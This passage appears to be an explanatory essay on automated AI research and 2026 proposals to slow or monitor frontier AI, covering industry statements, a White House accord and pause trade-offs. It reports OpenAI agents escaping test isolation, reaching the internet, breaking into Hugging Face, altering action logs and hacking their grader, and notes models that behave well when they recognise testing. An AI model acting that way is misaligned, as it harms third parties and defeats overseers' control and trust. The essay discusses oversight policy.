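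Most claims in AI research are about experiments, however, and no proof can establish that a training method will work on a larger model. Someone has to repeat the experiment, preferably with different test code and a different company's AI. Repeating one experiment in ten would take about a tenth of the computing power used for experiments, which is reasonable if it prevents months of work on false results.

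Safety research is harder to check than most research. Lermen points out that researchers can measure whether a model writes better code but have no comparable score for honesty, and that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. False successes reported by automated researchers could therefore be most convincing on the questions that matter most to governments.

### The calls to slow down

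In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

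Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents tests of their hacking skills, which they were supposed to take in isolation. The agents set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to alter the records of their actions. Amodei adds that they tried to hack the system that graded them, so this was partly a case of reward hacking that spread beyond the test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

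Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would stop companies from training models. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to allow this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

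Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, according to MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*. That article is skeptical of the rivals' sudden agreement. It argues that the model in the hacking incident was badly trained, not too clever, and raises the possibility that the companies mainly wanted time to fix their own problems. Both accounts could be right, since a badly trained model becomes more dangerous as it gets more capable.

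### Promises to the White House, and stricter proposals

The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord leaves room for later legislation. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

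The accord could still help with false results if the auditors are independent and can rerun experiments. It does much less to slow research down.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare stronger powers. They suggest that companies report standard figures on how much research AI does and how fast that research is going, because existing rules don't adequately cover AI that a company uses only internally. Outside experts could test such systems before the company uses them, or work inside the company, as US bank and nuclear inspectors do. Governments could also limit how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data center.

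Researchers seem to agree more about transparency than about limits. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all favored more transparency. The sample probably overstates the concern, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the team recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations.

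### For and against limits

Supporters of limits mainly argue that if AI research accelerates as Lifland and colleagues expect, governments will have little time to write rules after they see it happening. These supporters therefore want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. He argues that current models can teach them this, so researchers could now make good use of the extra time.

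Opponents can point to the harm a delay would do. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and if he is right, slowing it down would lead to more deaths. A country that slowed down alone could lose its lead to one that didn't. Shengjia Zhao, one of the employees who signed the July statement, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse its power by slowing every company except one it favors.

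The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved sharply within three months, which is a reason not to tie rules to a particular year. A rule that takes effect when AI reaches a measured level avoids this problem, but it needs measurements that neither a company nor its agents can fake. For now, monitoring is therefore easier to justify than a speed limit. It would help governments decide whether they need a limit, and help laboratories catch false results even if no limit is ever needed.

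### A pause or a winter

A deliberate pause would be a stall because research would slow, but it would not be an AI winter while money and interest lasted. Whoever ordered the pause could also set a condition for ending it, such as a safety test that the next model must pass. The officials who cut AI research in the 1970s set no such condition, and better results would not have satisfied many of them. The moratoriums on data centers differ from both because they restrict computing power for every use, safe or not.

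Research would also restart more easily after a pause than after a winter. A winter drives people out of the field, while companies in a pause could keep their staff, models and chips and put them to work on safety. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months. If that continued through a one-year pause in training larger models, companies would end the pause with about 3.3 times as much computing power as they had at the start. Progress could then jump unless the rules also limited how quickly companies could use the added computing power.

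A long pause could nevertheless cause a winter. OpenAI still relies on investors to cover its losses, and without new models to sell, it would have to ask them for more money with no date for the next product. A pause of a few months with a clear condition for restarting would probably be manageable. If the pause had no end date, lenders might leave before the safety work was finished.
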